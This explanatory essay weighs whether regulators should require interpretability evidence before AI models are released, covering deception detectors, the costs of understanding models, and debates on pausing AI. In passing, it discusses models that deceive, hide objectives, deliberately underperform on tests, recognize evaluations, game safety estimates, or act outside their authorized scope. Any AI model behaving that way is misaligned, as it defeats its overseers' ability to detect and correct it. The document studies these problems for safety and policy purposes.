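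Researchers often can't tell whether a language model that gives deceptive answers is planning to mislead or following a learned reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is deceptive in a sense, but it has probably learned a reflex and has no aim of misleading her. A detector that recognized this reflex perfectly might miss a model that was planning to deceive.

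Other common test cases are ambiguous in different ways. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, but the model may then be playing a part. Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model treats as true. If the model then contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be answering honestly from different information.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

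- Researchers could look for statements the model treats as false, without asking about its intentions. They would still need to establish what the model believes.
- They could take labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. This is sound for current models but may not remain so.
- They could plant deception by training, as in the auditing exercises, but the motives of the resulting model are just as hard to establish.
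- They could collect cases that occur naturally in use.
- They could hope that detectors developed on simple cases also work on complicated ones. This has often happened in machine learning, but only complicated examples could confirm it here.

They think these methods would help, but not enough. The shortage also affects detectors that never look inside a model, such as one that asks "did you just lie?" and analyses the replies. A regulator who chose behavioural evaluation instead would have the same trouble validating a test for deception. Tests of ability are much easier to validate, because evaluators can check whether the model completed the task.

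UK AISI also asks whether every deceptive system would have to use the same internal mechanism, which researchers do not know. If so, a detector validated on today's models might work on later ones. If not, a regulator might have to revalidate the detector for each new generation, using new examples of dangerous models, before it could judge that generation's first release. UK AISI also lists as unresolved whether lie detection works as well on more capable models as on weaker ones.

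### Relying on interpretability alone

Even a complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is safe. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, objects to the idea of checking every feature for danger. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that helps police find weapons, and the abilities that cause concern, such as hacking, depend on many features working together. The critique also repeats Hubinger's warning that a model might have no harmful plan for an examiner to find because it has never met a situation that called for one, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle.

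Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Writing in a personal capacity, he gave several reasons. Current tools miss things and make errors, and researchers have no independent account of how a network works to check their explanations against. A model seems to contain some clean structure and a great many untidy special cases, and Nanda could only guess that deception would be in the clean part. He also saw no good way to decide how much of a model an examiner must understand before ruling out deception.

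Nanda thinks behavioural methods have problems just as deep, and he objects to people who judge them strictly and interpretability leniently. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to prove a model harmful than to prove one safe. A regulator who agreed would stop and investigate after an alarming internal finding, but would not approve a model just because a scan found nothing alarming. He is least sure about what would happen if AI systems did interpretability research on a scale people could never match.

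Potts disputes the claim that nobody can meaningfully understand neural networks. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly and change any part of it. But people designed only the architecture and the training method, and the dispute is about whether anyone can understand what training produced. Potts's better evidence is that studying the insides of networks has already led to improvements, including better designs for image models.

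Potts and Nanda have similar views on near-term decisions. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, Potts says he would rely first on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, partly to strengthen those tests and partly because he expects them to fail eventually as the stakes rise. Nanda is less confident that interpretability will be ready to take over when the tests fail.

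*Putting up Bumpers* concludes that developers should combine many imperfect checks. It proposes at least six, largely independent of one another, including internal audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If a check raised a warning, developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

The benefit of combining interpretability with behavioural tests depends on the two failing for different reasons. If a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 1 per cent chance of passing both. If the same weakness defeats both tests, the second adds almost nothing. Nanda values interpretability partly for this reason, since even a weak internal signal helps if its errors are unrelated to those of behavioural tests. But if each test also independently fails 10 per cent of safe models,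 requiring a model to pass both would block 19 per cent of them. Regulators could reduce these false blocks by responding to a single alarm with more testing, though they would then need a rule for when to stop testing and decide.

The essay's proposal is for systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. Its author thinks that a model far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past every check in a way no human tester anticipated, and hopes that earlier AI systems will have helped develop better methods by then. Developers would have to recognize when they were approaching that point, which the author concedes would not be easy.

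## Whether an interpretability gate would stop AI progress

An interpretability gate can slow AI progress in two ways. Developers have to pay for the work of understanding each model, and if adequate tools don't exist yet, they have to wait for them. The effect could range from a modest slowdown to a halt, depending partly on which models the rule covers.

### The price of understanding a model

In 2020 Rohin Shah objected that Filan's approach would be too expensive, based on a rough calculation. Training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had by then spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one classifier, which comes to $2.5 million at $250,000 a year, or about 50,000 times the cost of training it. Shah noted that the $50 left out data collection, trial runs and the researchers' own time, and estimated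 that including them would lower the ratio to about 1,250.

Shah and Filan argued mostly about a much lower figure. Shah thought that even if Filan's research succeeded perfectly, so that the work of understanding a network grew only in proportion to its size, an understood system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. He later admitted that he had made this number up. Filan suspected it was too high, because researchers learn what to look for, but he agreed that a hundredfold cost would probably be too much.

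The ratio may also change as models grow. Suppose that building a model with N parameters costs an amount proportional to N, and understanding it costs an amount proportional to N^a. Then

cost of understanding ÷ cost of building ∝ N^a ÷ N = N^(a − 1).

If a = 1, the ratio stays the same at every model size. If a = 1.5, the ratio is 100^0.5 = 10 times worse for a model 100 times larger. Shah expected a to be greater than 1, because he doubted that researchers could easily find separate, understandable parts in a large network even if they existed.

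Filan replied that the cost of building also grows faster than N. He cited a paper on language models in which the error falls as C^(−0.05) when limited by training cost C, and as N^(−0.08) when limited by the number of parameters. Setting the two equal gives C = N^1.6, though he warned that the two might not be comparable. The ratio would then change as N^(a − 1.6), so it could rise or fall greatly from Shah's figure of 100 as N grows, depending on a.

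| Cost of understanding | Cost of building | Ratio for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| N | N | 100 |
| N^1.5 | N | 1,000 |
| N^1.5 | N^1.6 | 63 |
| N | N^1.6 | 6 |

Shah accepted 1.6 as a reasonable estimate but doubted that understanding would become relatively cheaper. The exponent for understanding is a guess in every row. Even in the most favourable row, a developer spends six times as much to understand a model as to build it. By comparison, the monitoring that OpenAI found costly increased computing use by only about 20 per cent.

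Shah also expected the work to get harder once models surpass people. Researchers can recognize a wheel detector because they know what a wheel is, but they may have no concept for what a model has detected in a protein. Any simplified description of a network's parts would also leave things out, possibly including something dangerous. Filan proposed retraining each part until it matched its description. He hoped the remaining errors would then be unrelated to one another and would make the system perform worse instead of causing a catastrophe.

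Developers might incur some of the cost only once. Engineers understand laptops because they developed them over many years, one component at a time. A developer could assemble a network from parts that it already understood, but Shah thought this would make the network much less competitive than one trained all at once. As a compromise, the developer could train a moderately capable system in one go, work out what its parts do, and reuse them in a stronger one. If that worked, a company would need to study only the new parts of each model, and a gate would cost it much less than Shah's ratio suggests.

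Developers could instead push a network towards a simpler structure during training, as Filan favoured. He pointed to a method that trains networks so that small decision trees can represent them. Shah noted that on a speech-recognition task the ordinary network scored about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. Filan considered the method an early attempt that others might improve. A gate that rewarded such designs could still slow progress by making models weaker, even if inspecting them took no time or money.

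### Handing the work to machines

Labor made up nearly all of Shah's bill, and AI systems now do part of that work. By 2025, Anthropic was using AI to label the features it found, including the 30 million or more in Claude 3 Sonnet, a method Amodei called autointerpretability. If a person needed one minute to label each feature, 30 million would take 250 working years of 2,000 hours, or about $62 million at Shah's rate. A billion features would take more than 8,000 years and cost about $2 billion. With automation, the main cost is computing power.

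However, labels give little information about how features work together. Researchers call a group of interacting features a circuit. When Claude answers that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". In 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. AI agents can now carry out whole audits, as in AuditBench, but they still miss many planted flaws.

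The labour required is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2020, but the reliability of the automated work is now a stronger one. If an AI system labels a billion features and gets 99 per cent of them right, 10 million labels are wrong, and a regulator wouldn't know which. Filan's condition that any machine-learning inspector must first be verified would address part of this problem. He suggested working in steps, with verified systems helping to check more powerful ones. Each step would make the gate take longer.

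A member of ARC, the Alignment Research Center, has described a plan that could leave even less work for people. An algorithm would detect structure as training adds it to a model, and use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on a given range of inputs. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate. If the estimator worked, a regulator could set a maximum probability and check a model against it using some computing time. But the plan is still a hope. Training against the estimate would also raise the problem Amodei warned about, that the model might learn to score well on the test without becoming safer.

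### The wait for better tools

In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which looks ambitious given progress so far. Meeting that goal might still not be enough for a gate, because the undetected problems could include the rare hidden objective that worries regulators most.

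Amodei also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, in which every advance in interpretability improves the odds. A gate would limit deployment to the pace of whichever advanced more slowly.

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how fast its rivals are moving. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. If a developer stops for t months while an equally capable rival continues at that rate, the rival will be able to complete tasks 2^(t/4) times as long. That ratio is 1.3 after six weeks, 1.7 after three months, and 8 after a year. If the trend lasted, it would exceed 30,000 after five years.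 A rival able to complete tasks eight times as long would not necessarily earn eight times as much money, and the delayed developer could learn from the rival's products, but few companies or governments would willingly fall a year behind.

The gap grows with each new model only if the gate delays work on later ones. If every model had to wait three months before release while its developer kept building the next one, the developer's products would always be about 1.7-fold behind but would improve as quickly as before. If the developer had to wait for approval before using a model to build its successor, each wait would lengthen the cycle and the losses would accumulate, as in the AI research loop.

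Amodei proposed that if export controls on chips put democratic countries one or two years ahead of China, they could use some of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. With a doubling every four months, a two-year lead is a 64-fold advantage, and using one year of it would leave an eightfold advantage. Amodei thought that without a lead, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Commercial pressure has a similar effect on companies, which is a large part of why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

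His dates don't quite fit together, however. If the most powerful systems arrived in 2027 and democratic countries used their whole two-year lead, it would run out in 2029, before the earliest date he gives for a mature "MRI for AI". A gate that required one would therefore outlast the lead unless Anthropic met its earlier goal, though a gate that accepted partial evidence might not.

### What each rule would stop

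How much a gate would slow progress depends on which models it covers, when it applies, and how many countries adopt it.

| Rule | In one country | In many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding of every model | New releases stop there, and developers sell and train elsewhere | New releases stop until the science catches up, perhaps for many years |
| A targeted internal test above a capability threshold | A few companies face delays and false blocks, and foreign rivals gain on them | All leading developers face similar delays, so none gains much |
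| An interpretability test at public release only | Customers wait, while developers keep using their models internally | Companies' private models pull further ahead of public ones, and lower revenue slows research somewhat |

Nobody can fully explain how any large language model works, so a rule requiring a full explanation would block all of them, including small ones that pose little danger. If only one country adopted the rule, it would mostly move the industry elsewhere. If all the leading countries did, it would amount to a moratorium on new releases, and on development too if it applied before training.

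A targeted test requires much less. It might check whether a model's internal signals show that it is deliberately underperforming on a dangerous-capability test or that it recognizes an evaluation. Another option, suggested by Shah, is to train a model in a particular environment and then look inside it for a prohibited kind of reasoning. The models or environments could be small to keep the cost manageable, but a regulator would then have to show that the findings apply to large models, as with the proposal for published analog models.

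The threshold matters because smaller models may not be cheaper to test. A $10 million inspection would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. Without a threshold, the gate would favour the largest companies. A threshold based on the number of parameters or training computation would encourage developers to build capable models just below it. One based on measured ability would be harder to avoid, but evaluators would have to test models to know which ones the gate covered.

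Even a targeted test can end up blocking models in general if the tools are immature and the developer has the burden of proof, as under the British certificate. Britain would suffer much of the harm, since developers could keep selling elsewhere while British users lost access.

A gate at public release would slow research least. Developers would mainly lose sales, and safety researchers inside the companies could keep working on the strongest models.

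Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI still shipped a smaller model, so holding back one system did not stop its business. A well-designed gate might have the same effect.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI made the decision itself, based on the model's behavior, and could choose which model to hold back. A gate that required full understanding would have blocked the smaller model as well. The case also shows the disadvantage of acting alone, because Anthropic released two new frontier models in November. If GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough, OpenAI lost some ground to its competitor unnecessarily. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this was a false block.

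### Money for interpretability

Supporters of a gate can answer that the waiting time is not fixed, because companies would spend far more on understanding their best models if they couldn't sell them otherwise. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and, like Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made this argument about safety standards in general in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in 2025. He estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety and that drug companies spend much more. A drug company's safety researchers get its product approved before competitors' products, so their colleagues respect them instead of resenting the delay.

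Tegmark's other example was nuclear power. As he described the rule, before building a reactor, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, but it can choose any design that meets the limit. An AI regulator could likewise set a maximum risk and let companies find the cheapest way to prove they had met it. This rule would be an interpretability gate only if no other kind of evidence were good enough.

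Ball replied that most safety regulators do not ask companies to prove a negative. Aviation authorities, for example, require positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, that inspectors can compare with a technical standard. They do not require proof that the aircraft will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write similar statements for something as general as a language model. Interpretability might eventually make them possible if researchers could identify components that appear in many models and test each one, but companies do not yet have such components to submit for inspection.

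More money would probably help most on work with known steps, such as labelling features or planting flaws in models for tools to find, and less on the unsolved question of how much of a model an examiner must understand before ruling out deception. Some commercial demand for interpretability exists without a gate. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to sell it to industries that value explanations. He noted that lenders cannot use opaque models for some mortgage decisions because the law requires them to explain those decisions. This law is effectively a narrow interpretability gate, and it has not noticeably slowed AI progress.

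The extra research could also speed up progress. A contributor to *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*, an online discussion, expected that researchers who understand networks would find wasteful or duplicated computation in them and build more capable designs long before learning how to make the systems safe. On this view, interpretability leads to safety only if work on capabilities stops in the meantime. Potts's examples of better image models give this worry some support. If the contributor is right, a gate at public release could lead to research that makes unreleased models stronger. A gate that also applied before training or internal use would at least make developers wait before using the new designs.

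### Would a halt be bad?

Some people would welcome a gate that stopped the most advanced work. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

In his debate with Ball, Tegmark defended the statement by distinguishing technologies that societies can make safer through trial and error from those where one mistake would be too many. Societies made cars safer by watching accidents and adding seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits, but they do not let people buy hydrogen bombs and learn from the results. Tegmark put superintelligence in the second group because he thought losing control of it could end humanity. He saw little loss in waiting, because controllable tools such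 as AlphaFold and self-driving cars could keep improving. He would prefer safe superintelligence in 20 years to a sprint that produced it in three.

Ball first objected to the definition of superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 a system might have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. A law against superintelligence might ban it anyway. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could name unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require developers to convince independent experts that their systems would not cause them. The difficulty then lies in the standard of proof. If no developer could meet that standard, the law would ban the system without defining superintelligence.

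Ball also thought researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system, in a controlled setting, to learn whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, and he feared that the group would become a monopoly or a global government cartel. He thought a country that slowed down while others continued would put itself at a serious disadvantage, and he doubted that enough countries would agree to stop together.

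Ball preferred to let technical standards develop over a decade or more while courts dealt with harm through lawsuits. He conceded that lawsuits work badly for disasters that would cost more than the company responsible could pay. Tegmark pointed out that after an extinction there would be nobody to pay. Ball thought extinction was less likely than Tegmark did, and suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the government. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for his view of how companies behave at release, but the July break-in suggests that a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

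*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) makes the fullest case that a halt would make AI more dangerous. Belrose argues that people rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so safety researchers need to test their ideas on real models and correct their mistakes. She says a pause would leave them working on older, weaker systems. She cites the years before 2020, when researchers had no powerful language models and relied mostly on theory. In her view, that work contributed very little and sometimes spread misleading ideas.

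She also expects a pause to create a hardware overhang. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. If that trend continued while training was paused, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, models might improve so suddenly that nobody had time to correct their faults. At the same rate, a gate that halted training for the five to ten years Amodei expected interpretability to need would create an overhang of 4 to 16 times. Lifting the gate gradually would reduce the jump, but *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts that politics would make the end of a pause sudden or haphazard.

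These arguments apply mainly to a halt in training. Under a release gate, researchers inside the companies could still study the newest models, and developers would keep using better chips, so there would be little overhang inside the laboratories. The public would see a larger jump when a delayed model came out. A gate that checked each model separately would also have no single end date, because developers could release each model as soon as the evidence was good enough.

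Belrose's argument about location applies to any strict gate that only some countries adopt. She expects the researchers who care least about safety to join laboratories abroad, remotely if necessary, while the other countries' governments compete for investment. Some illegal laboratories would rent foreign computers to avoid detection. A gate that took a few weeks to pass would give people much less reason to leave than one that nobody could pass.

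She also opposes a global pause, even if countries could agree on one, because she thinks enforcing it would require something close to a world government. In replies to readers, she put the chance of permanent tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause succeeded, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. On those estimates, an enforced pause is clearly not worth the risk. One critic of her essay pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mostly limited the spread of nuclear weapons without producing a dictatorship. Anyone who expects AI inspections to work as they do under that treaty will put the risk of tyranny far lower. The critic also said that most people proposing a pause wanted temporary limits to lead to a system that would allow models once developers had shown them to be safe, which is much closer to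 a deployment gate.

Expectations about the speed of progress also divide the two sides. In an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarizes interviews with relatively optimistic researchers, including himself. They were often optimistic because they believed that advanced AI would arrive gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. Belrose shares that belief and worries that a pause would make progress less gradual. If Filan was right that the danger could jump suddenly around human level, steady progress up to that point would give little warning. Delaying such a system could then be worthwhile despite the drawbacks, if developers used the time to find a better way of checking it.
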